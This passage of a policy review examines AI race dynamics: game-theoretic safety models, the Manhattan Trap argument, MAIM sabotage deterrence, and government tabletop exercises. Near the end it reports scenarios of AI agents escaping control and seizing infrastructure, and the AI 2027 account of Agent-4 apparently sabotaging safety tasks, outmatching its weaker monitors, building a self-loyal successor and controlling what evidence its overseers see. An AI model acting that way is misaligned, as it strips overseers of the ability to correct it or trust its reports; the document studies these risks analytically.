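| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, because a team may already be ahead, in which case skipping precautions only makes its own victory more dangerous. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones skip the most precautions, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When every team's capability is known to all, two strong teams can discover that they are nearly level, and both then drop their precautions. The second row shows the opposite effect, since teams may also learn that they are far apart, and the leader then has less reason to skip precautions. In the last row, going from five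 teams to two at full information cuts the risk from 67 to 42 percent, which gives some support to Aschenbrenner's case for merging the American companies.

It would be a mistake to conclude that presidents should not be briefed. Ignorance is safest in the model only when a government doesn't know its own side's capability either, and a government cannot forget what its own companies have shown it. Besides, the model covers facts that both sides know, whereas an intelligence briefing is secret. The same formulas can be extended to that case. Take two bitter rivals (e = 1, µ = 2) with capabilities of 1.5 and 1. If each knows only its own capability, each chooses a safety level of half that figure, so the stronger side wins with a 25 percent risk of disaster. Now suppose one side secretly learns where the other stands, and the other carries on unaware:

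- If the stronger side learns it, it can raise its safety almost to 1 and still win, so the risk nearly disappears.
- If the weaker side learns it, it can cut its safety to just under 0.25 and overtake, which makes the risk slightly more than 75 percent.
- If both sides learn it, the risk is 50 percent.

A briefing is most useful for safety when it accurately shows a leading country how far ahead it is. If it wrongly puts the rival close behind, the leader cuts corners as if the race were tied. Albert Einstein, whose letter had alerted Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb, later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

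Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model. In *Racing to the Precipice* the team with the highest score always wins. In their version a higher score only improves the odds, by an amount that depends on how "decisive" the race is. If one side's score is ahead by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)),

where m is the decisiveness. With a score 0.1 higher, a state wins about 52 percent of the time if m = 1 and 65 percent if m = 6. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety is again Δ/e.

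When the model includes luck, shared knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in some races. For example, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, it is more dangerous only when m, which measures how decisive the race is, is above about 6. In less decisive races, shared knowledge is safer. Evenly matched rivals have little reason to cut corners if the result is mostly luck, and shared knowledge still shows weak states that they are too far behind to bother. Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, both sides take less care, because each bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness.

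Their historical cases suggest that accurate information about a rival can slow a race or speed it up. One is the "missile gap", to which Lovely compared the AI race. Nikita Khrushchev had boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the United States hurried to build its own. It had 40 missiles by 1961, when it learned how few the Soviets had. Honest disclosure might have prevented that race. Sputnik had the opposite effect. It showed Washington that a rival it had underestimated was slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower sped up a satellite programme he had been content to leave slow. These are a few chosen cases, and the missile gap fits the model only loosely, because the Americans held a false belief, while the states in the model are merely uncertain. They do show that the effect of a briefing depends on the size of the gap and whether the estimate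 is right.

The policy advice that follows is to share information early, while progress is unpredictable, and more cautiously near the end. The atomic bomb race roughly followed this pattern. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on all sides were still publishing. By 1942, the Americans could forecast how long the work would take and were already concealing their results.

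But secrecy near the end of a race would also make the race harder to stop. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms approach a danger threshold and can slow down together. High risk rules out perpetual racing, but hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that some capabilities are hidden anyway, because outsiders see a firm's internal models only after a lag, when the firm deploys them. Governments that want an agreement therefore need some openness, even though openness makes rivals cut corners in a decisive race.

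### The Manhattan Trap

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be very powerful, but they don't say how it would affect the balance of power. In *The Manhattan Trap*, written a month after the Commission proposed its Manhattan Project for AGI, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two of the racers' assumptions for the sake of argument.

Katzke and Futerman's argument rests on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden leap in power, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual rise. Superintelligence must also be able to defeat nuclear deterrence, or a rival could still threaten to retaliate. The second assumption is that governments understand all this, act rationally and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, a race leads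 to three dangers, and a country would have to get past all of them to win.

**War between great powers.** If superintelligence can disarm a nuclear power, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might attack its data centres or chip factories before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. They might hold back for one of three reasons. They may not have grasped what superintelligence means, but then there is no race to win. They may not know about the project, but its power use, supply chains and staff would probably reveal it. Or they may believe they can still win, which requires a close race. In the earlier model, Δ is then small, and the leader can do very little on safety without losing its lead. Better protection against spies gives rivals more reason to attack the project, because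 they can no longer steal the technology.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also think a race would make war more likely, but they are less sure that a country would go to war to stop a rival's AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. It is also hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless, though the United States did risk nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues see other routes to war. AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides may expect to win. A race would also speed up the automation of warfare, leaving less time to think in a crisis, and would add to the tension over Taiwan and its chip factories. Leaders would not have to believe in superintelligence for war to start in these ways, so this part of the argument is stronger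 than a prediction of preventive attack.

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* argues that if superintelligence would give its builder an overwhelming military advantage, as the racers assume, then losing control of it becomes both worse and more likely. It would be worse because the system could defeat its builder's army too. It would be more likely because an advantage that large requires very fast progress, which leaves little time to develop methods of control, some of which may stop working as systems become more capable. Competition also draws people and computers away from safety research. The claim about severity follows almost by definition, but the claim about likelihood depends on whether safety research can keep pace, for example by using the same AI systems. The paper doesn't settle that question or estimate how likely loss of control is.

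**The erosion of democracy.** Like Forethought, Katzke and Futerman worry about the power that a national project would give the few people who control it. They argue that a race makes this worse because the work has to be fast and secret, and the public would have no say. An American victory that left a handful of officials or executives in charge of everything would defeat the purpose that supporters often give for racing, which is to defend liberal democracy against Chinese authoritarianism.

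The argument works only against people who accept its assumptions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions the first, that the winner would get a decisive advantage, and Rendall and colleagues note that espionage might make any advantage short-lived. If so, there is less to fear from losing and less reason for anyone to attack. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that their argument doesn't apply to a government that merely wants better AI than China's, as it wants better aircraft. It does apply to Aschenbrenner and the Commission, because their case for haste depends on the winner getting a decisive advantage. But even against them, *The Manhattan Trap* has so far shown only that racing is very dangerous, and someone who favors racing can agree with that and still think losing would be worse.

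### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

The usual reply is that a country that holds back hands the lead to one that doesn't. Aschenbrenner considers arms control for superintelligence unstable because "breakout" would be too easy, and the first side to cheat might reach superintelligence before the other could respond. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, quotes a related argument from Hunter Ash, who rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. A country can build bombs without firing them, which makes deterrence possible. Ash argues that building AGI and using it are the same act, so a side that has held back has nothing to retaliate with.

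In game theory, this reply describes a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think the race is instead a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt or coordination game, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

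The difference comes down to whether a country would still want to race if it knew that its rival had stopped. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, work out the condition. The first country to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If both go at the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country also does a certain amount of expected harm to both, which can be called h. Against a rival that is not accelerating, a country that speeds up therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses h. This gives two cases:

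- If (0.5 − x)(A − B) > h, the race is a prisoner's dilemma.
- If (0.5 − x)(A − B) < h, it is a trust game.

With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, for example, the dividing line is at h = 1.6.

The forum post calculates how likely losing control of AI must be before the game changes. If winning is worth W and losing control does harm D, the threshold is W/(W + D). That is 50 percent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect the threshold, because a country whose rival has stopped cannot lose. One reader objected that the prize might be enormous too, particularly to a leader who expects superintelligence to prevent death from old age, which would raise the threshold.

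Other models reach different conclusions mainly because they treat disaster differently. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) finds a prisoner's dilemma, but it measures a country's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Disaster doesn't appear in that formula, so no level of risk could make restraint worthwhile in the model. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China that ends in mutual sabotage. When he adds existential risks that build up over time, cooperation may become possible.

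The same race can be a prisoner's dilemma for a president who thinks loss of control is very unlikely and a trust game for one who doesn't. The two governments may also disagree about which game they are in, and one that thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma will race even if the other is willing to stop.

### How much trust it takes

Showing that the race is a trust game doesn't refute the reply, because in every game that Abraham and colleagues analyse, a country should accelerate if it expects its rival to. This follows from their assumption that one racer is enough to cause all of the shared harm, so a country that holds back alone prevents none of it. They acknowledge that a second racer might add to the danger, in which case restraint by one side would be worth more.

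Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing is rational even for a government worried about losing control of a superintelligence. The United States believes it has a 90 percent chance of controlling one, and so a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. An agreement that brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 percent would reverse that decision.

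How confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before doing so itself depends on the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for each side if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps these last two numbers, but the text makes the meaning clear.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore believe verification could work even if it is far from perfect.

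The one-in-nine figure, however, is sensitive to the assumed payoffs. If being the only one to hold back is worth −10 instead of 0, a country must be 58 percent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. A supporter of racing would say that −10 is more realistic, because a country without superintelligence would be at the mercy of one that had it. Katzke and Futerman can answer that mutual racing should then score much lower than 1, since it may end in war or loss of control. The two sides disagree about how much worse it is to be dominated than to take part in a race that may ruin everyone, and game theory cannot settle that.

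Verification has also become harder. Katzke and Futerman rely on research into why arms control is rare, which found that inspections often reveal too much about a country's other weapons. They thought superintelligence would be an easier case because it would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see and which differ from those for civilian AI. This argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now, because American companies now build enormous data centres for ordinary commercial AI, so a very large one is no longer a sign of a secret project. Katzke and Futerman had warned that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken their argument.

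In Abraham and colleagues' repeated version of the game, each country can punish the other for accelerating by accelerating too. While AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, this threat and the steady returns from ordinary AI give both countries reason to hold back. These incentives weaken as AGI gets closer, because the first country to reach it ends the game. If countries hold back only for these reasons, an agreement is easiest to keep while AGI still seems far away, when governments also feel the least need for one.

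A leading country might nevertheless do better to pause alone. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of losing control and that pausing removes this risk but slows a country down. The following figures come from applying their formulas to a winner-takes-all race in which skill counts for much more than luck. If two countries are equally capable, neither gains by breaking a mutual pause once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If one is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time when both race or both pause, it should pause whatever its rival does once that ratio reaches about 1.4, even though its chance of winning falls to 62 percent if the rival races. The country behind should not join the pause until the ratio reaches 3.6.

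In that middle range, advocates of racing are right that restraint helps the rival, but the leader is still better off pausing because it would probably win anyway and would avoid the risk of its own recklessness. The country behind remains a danger. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which that country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer as long as both countries gain more from the exchange than from racing. American export controls on chips do the opposite, withholding technology rather than sharing it.

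## The proposal to deter rivals by threatening sabotage

Katzke and Futerman gave the danger of attack by rivals as a reason not to start an American superintelligence project. Three months later, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed using the same danger as a deterrent. It argues that no government will race to build superintelligence if every government knows that rivals would sabotage the attempt.

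Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which sold training data to AI developers and the Pentagon. All three agree with advocates of racing to superintelligence that it might give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, but they expect China to sabotage any Manhattan Project to build it.

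### The three parts

The first part, deterrence, is aimed at rival states. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and nearly all the later debate has been about it.

Nonproliferation is meant to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and criminals, who are harder to deter than states. AI could let people with little training break into computer systems or design biological viruses. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced chips much as they track nuclear material. They also want companies to protect model weights from theft and build in safeguards against misuse.

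Competitiveness means using AI widely in the economy and the armed forces, and making chips at home so that a war over Taiwan would not cut off the supply. This part of the proposal is the closest to what American governments already do.

Deterrence and nonproliferation conflict over computer security. Keeping model weights from criminals requires strong defences, but MAIM works only if rival states can see into a project and disrupt it. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might not want companies to reach the highest level of cybersecurity. Defences that stop criminals but not Chinese intelligence would be hard to calibrate, and AI is making this harder by giving criminals better tools.

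### How the deterrence would work

In outline, MAIM has four steps:

1. A state starts a project that could leave its rivals helpless. Ordinary AI development does not count. The clearest case is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people. This is the process that Aschenbrenner expected to cause an intelligence explosion.
2. Rivals find out, at first through espionage.
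3. They respond in stages, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Each stage gives the other side a chance to stop.
4. Fear of all this brings governments to negotiate. They accept inspections, and if a recursion ever takes place, it does so slowly, under joint supervision and with shared benefits.

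Hendrycks and colleagues think the first three steps already describe the world, with no treaty needed. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that states have both the motive and the means for sabotage. The motive is the one Katzke and Futerman described: a state fears for its own survival whether its rival keeps control of a superintelligence or loses it. States have the means because data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and colleagues do not call for attacks, but they want governments to manage a danger that they believe exists anyway, for example by making clear what would provoke them and by building data centres far from cities.

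So MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the prediction into three premises and gives his own probability for each:

- China expects that an American monopoly on superintelligence would leave it nearly powerless (70 percent).
- If so, China carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
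- If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying the probabilities of the three premises (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives about 25 percent. By Delaney's definition, though, the first two premises are enough for a six-month delay, so the chance of such a delay is 42 percent. All these figures are guesses. One reader, counting mild forms of sabotage, put the three at 90, 95 and 70 percent, which gives 60 percent. Another thought 70 percent was too high for the first, because elderly party leaders would find the idea outlandish and Chinese technology executives would always assure them that the country was close behind.

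### Red lines

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM inverts this logic, because nuclear peace lasted when neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM keeps both sides ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the parallel was only a teaching aid. They liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and their argument requires it to hold only for some years, until states can verify a more stable arrangement. The Iranian case is closer in form, but the United States and China could each answer an attack with nuclear weapons, which Iran did not have.

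Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, AI progress comes in small steps. A state could approach superintelligence without any single step being large enough to justify an attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this the salami-slicing problem in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a usable red line, and that red lines can be somewhat vague. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "AGI" would be too vague to deter anyone.

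An ambiguous red line probably works less well for AI than for attacks on power grids. A government has little reason to come close to attacking a power grid in peacetime, but AI companies have commercial reasons to automate more of their research every month. Since the red line is *fully* autonomous research, a company could also keep a few people involved and say it had not crossed the line.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks this line comes far too late. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, he writes that a system good enough for ordinary software development may be close to being able to run a recursion. He would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres, which outsiders can watch more easily. Everyone would then wait longer for some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections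 could support earlier red lines if a recursion proved too close to superintelligence. Earlier red lines would bring MAIM closer to a proposal that MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, made in *Time* in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI, which its members would enforce, if necessary, by bombing a rogue data centre.

An appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* lists sophisticated cyberattack, expert virology and autonomous AI research among the critical capabilities. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability in one of its systems. OpenAI's "critical" rating need not match the paper's threshold. But if a company with full access to its own model is unsure whether the model has crossed such a threshold, a foreign government relying on spies will be even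 less sure.

### Visibility

AI has no equivalent of the early-warning systems that detect incoming missiles, a difficulty that Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* calls "threshold observability". In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that MAIM depends on states seeing each other's progress, and that this is harder than its proponents admit.

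In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published the same month as the strategy, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) expected the result to be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each side would watch the other with near-paranoia, unable to tell when the critical moment had come. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections and agreed stages of escalation would reduce the danger. They are right that the uncertainty would exist anyway, but a government that has announced it will attack under certain conditions is under more pressure to act on a doubtful report than one that has not.

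Abecassis points out that the remedy is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state can hardly threaten to punish something it cannot detect without inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja would avoid this by starting with espionage, which intelligence agencies already carry out, and adding inspections later. This is plausible as long as the companies are easy to spy on.

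Events in 2026 suggest how long outsiders can remain unaware. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May. The company did not give even a partial public account until the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that the situation was much worse than it had implied. Foreign spies may have known sooner. But Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to produce superintelligence in months to years, and if it took only months, a delay of two or three months would use up most of the warning time.

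More efficient training will also make projects easier to hide. A reader of Delaney's review calculated that if the compute needed for a given result keeps falling threefold each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost about $4 million in five years (3⁵ = 243). Wildeford and Delaney add that developers may be able to spread training over many sites or conceal data centres underground. Neither change would hide everything, because recursive self-improvement needs chips to run thousands of AI researchers as well as to train them. A small secret project would also have to overtake much larger open ones.

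In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, one defender of MAIM agreed that limited visibility makes it less stable than nuclear deterrence, but thought this would matter little while security was terrible and there were few frontier data centres. The commenter suggested that states might later agree to keep their compute centralised, or threaten to sabotage anyone who built a large data centre underground.

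### Stopping a project in time

A state that detects a rival's recursion still has to stop it before it produces superintelligence. Abecassis cites forecasts in which the recursion gets there in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections run from months to years, long enough to intervene. If they are wrong, Mazarr points out that the first state to reach superintelligence might be able to block the attack meant to stop it.

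Sabotage may also do too little damage. Developers can restart training from a saved version and rebuild data centres. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI's Abecassis. He adds that in the tabletop exercises he knew of, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. *Against racing to AGI* likewise concludes that deterrence would slow AI progress rather than halt it permanently.

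A simple calculation shows how reliable sabotage would have to be. Suppose winning is worth W to a state, and that having its project wrecked leaves it worse off by C than if it had never raced. If the chance that sabotage fails is q, racing pays when

qW > (1 − q)C, that is, when q > C/(W + C).

If the gain from winning is nine times the loss from a sabotaged project, racing is worthwhile for a state with more than a 10 percent chance of surviving sabotage. The prize is supposed to be mastery of the world, so the ratio could be far higher, and sabotage would then have to be almost certain to succeed to deter anyone. A state could instead increase its rival's potential loss by threatening a wider war. If that loss equalled the gain from winning, sabotage would need to work only half the time. This is why Abecassis expects MAIM to drift from deterrence by denial (making the attempt fail) towards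 deterrence by punishment, which is more likely to escalate.

Rehman and colleagues in effect put C near zero, because a state that halts its programme to avoid sabotage has lost the programme anyway and might as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that states should threaten only the most dangerous kinds of work. A state that gives up recursion can then keep the rest of its AI development, which it would otherwise risk losing. They add that a rival determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down even if no attack came.

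### Credible threats

A threat works only if the other side believes it. During the Cold War each superpower could be fairly sure that the other would answer a nuclear attack, but it is much less certain that China would bomb US data centres over something they might soon produce. Wildeford and Delaney note that the US government said in its 2018 nuclear policy review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. According to Delaney, China also seems to have no long-range missiles that the United States could recognise as non-nuclear at launch, so even a limited strike might look like the start of a nuclear war. RAND's critics doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

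Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand the stakes. They say mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. States can also start with cyberattacks, which are already common, rather than missiles, and show they are serious by escalating in stages. Wildeford and Delaney also object that the victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja think this matters little, because MAIM relies on stopping the project rather than on retaliating, and a company that expects sabotage has reason to hold back no matter who might carry it out.

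Even with the staged approach, the attacks that a government would readily order tend only to delay a project, and those that might end it carry the greatest risk of war. The reader who gave mild Chinese sabotage a 95 percent chance gave direct strikes only about 20 percent. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

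### Vulnerability or resilience

Supporters of MAIM therefore want AI projects to stay vulnerable, whereas RAND's analysts have proposed making them more resilient. Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI. The United States would gather better intelligence and avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would disperse and protect its data centres, and prepare society for AI-assisted terrorism and AI systems that escape control. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience first and aim neither to win the race nor to slow it.

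Which side has the better case depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects many small steps, uneven across fields, with years between a discovery and its use in factories or weapons. If he is right, no country would suddenly gain the power to subdue the others, and under MAIM great powers would be threatening war for little reason. But if a recursion could open a huge lead within months, well-protected data centres would make an uncontrolled project harder to stop, and rivals might see the protection as preparation for a bid for dominance.

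Wildeford and Delaney mention a third option, which keeps an outright American victory possible. The United States could harden and conceal its AI projects and promise massive retaliation for any attack on them. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear red lines.

### Uptake by governments

No government is known to have adopted MAIM. The CAIS Action Fund, a sister organisation of Hendrycks's centre, has urged policymakers to implement it. Mazarr judges that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think in these terms. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, and Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. In June 2026 Trump set the aim of a decisive and enduring advantage over all adversaries, which is close to what MAIM is supposed to deter.

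Several American companies openly plan to automate AI research, and Abecassis asks why nobody yet sees threats or sabotage in response, beyond export controls. This is awkward for the claim that MAIM already describes the world. The sabotage may be secret, no project may have come close enough to alarm anyone, or governments may not believe in superintelligence. There is some sign of growing alarm in Beijing. Gunitsky (2026) reported in *We're all going to die?* that China's minister of state security wrote in September 2026 that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. MAIM requires that kind of fear, but a government can also respond to it by strengthening its defences or speeding up its own AI.

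## Exercises in which leaders are briefed on an AI breakthrough

MAIM and the case for racing both depend on what governments would do if they learned that a rival, or one of their own companies, had moved far ahead in AI. Until 2026 governments had hardly ever received such news, so researchers used tabletop exercises to study how they might react. In these exercises, people play officials or company executives and decide how to respond to an imaginary crisis described by a facilitator.

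### Two kinds of game

*Intelligence Rising* is a board game about an AI race in which teams, usually four, compete as governments, such as those of China and the United States, and companies, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). Facilitators who ran 43 games over four years found that races tended to make the game's world less stable. International agreements came up repeatedly, and so did problems in keeping them. Cybersecurity or an unexpected crisis could change the course of a whole game. These are the facilitators' reflections on their own games, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it does.

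RAND's "Day After" exercises have only one side. Ten to 16 people typically play the Principals Committee, the president's most senior national-security officials, with a facilitator as national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead, in a world otherwise like today's. They discuss options that their imaginary staff has prepared and recommend a course to the president. In a second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse. The exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation, so RAND can repeat it with many groups. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now refers to hundreds.

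### What players did with the news

The RAND scenario closest to the debate about racing is Two Moonshots, which Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. In six runs, intelligence agencies first told players that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had passed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked the government for direct support.

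Players wanted to know whether the claims in the briefing were true. The Chinese timetable assumed AGI was at most a year away, and the American company had an obvious interest in its own claim. Players also wanted to know whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would were more willing to act aggressively, even if that meant bypassing normal government procedures. Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving companies sensitive or even classified data.

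Not all the players wanted to race. Those who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back Chinese AI, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. They had all heard the same briefing, and, as in the game theory, their choice depended on how dangerous they thought AI itself was. Their earlier opinions probably mattered more than the briefing, but confirming that would take a survey before and after the game.

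*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise about loss of control, held in the spring of 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack of unknown origin has taken over vehicles, drones, and water and power systems across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents under no one's control, which are spreading through the world's computer systems and have begun to take over factories.

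In the first turn, every group tried to work out whether China or an escaped AI was responsible, because the two called for conflicting responses. If China had attacked, players considered it an act of war and wanted to deter or forestall a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If an AI had escaped, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. Players looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

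Once all four groups knew an AI was responsible, they called for international cooperation, including with China, and thought a back channel set up beforehand would have helped. They also wanted to attack the AI but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. In every run, some players also wanted plans for continuing AI research during the crisis, since the country would need AI to defend itself against AI. A disaster caused by AI can therefore be a reason to build more AI, even when no rival is winning.

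*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises run by RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model, "FlowGPT", for large-scale cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed and funded its developer. To act against the developer, ministers would have had to admit their own failure and damage a strategic asset. They also had no reliable way to test the model, so they depended on what the developer chose to tell them. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, and the government lost what leverage it had.

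In all three reports, players lacked technical facts and had nobody independent to ask. The scenario writers withheld those facts on purpose, but this is still probably the most reliable finding of the series, because players who disagreed about nearly everything else made the same complaint, and the officials among them knew from experience what their agencies could find out.

### The AI Futures Project's games and "AI 2027"

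The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, runs longer games in which someone plays the AI. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes taking that role. Each 30-minute round represented a few months, and the AI grew more capable during the game. Chance helped decide whether it was on humanity's side, against it or somewhere in between. Adler notes that he is not a superintelligence and that a real one would probably have better plans than his.

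One participant played two versions that differed mainly in which government took the danger seriously. In the first, an unusually competent and worried American administration led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was worried and competent, and determined to prevent both a catastrophe and American dominance. The AIs won easily, and the participant noted that China had much less leverage. These are only two games, but the second casts some doubt on MAIM, which depends on China being able to stop an American project that it fears.

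The Project is better known for *AI 2027*, a written scenario from 2025 that follows AI month by month towards superintelligence. Nobody played or observed the events in it. The writers call it their best guess and say they aimed for accurate prediction, not advice. They based it partly on about 25 tabletop exercises, so it does not independently confirm what happens in the games.

The decision comes in the autumn of 2027. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses an AI called Agent-4 to do most of its research. An older model, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4's workings improves its performance on some safety tasks, almost as if it had been sabotaging them. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it thinks a lot about deception and AI takeover, sometimes when its work gives it no reason to. Each sign could be harmless on its own. Agent-4 also runs the company's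 cybersecurity, and the Agent-3 copies that check its code are much less intelligent.

A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the press. Amid public anger, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, which *AI 2027* shows hearing two cases:

- **For stopping:** Years of progress are happening in weeks, the whole project depends on Agent-4, and if it is working against its makers there is a serious chance that AI will take over.
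- **For continuing:** The evidence is inconclusive, and the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind. A slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government could sabotage DeepCent, probably by military force, or negotiate a last-minute treaty.

The chief executive proposes a compromise in which work would continue at almost full speed, with extra safety training and closer monitoring. In one ending the committee votes 6–4 to continue. A few quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the problem, and Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to itself. The successor then controls which evidence the committee sees. By November the American lead has grown to three months, and China offers large concessions in return for a pause. The president agrees with the company's leaders when they ask, "Why stop when we are winning?"

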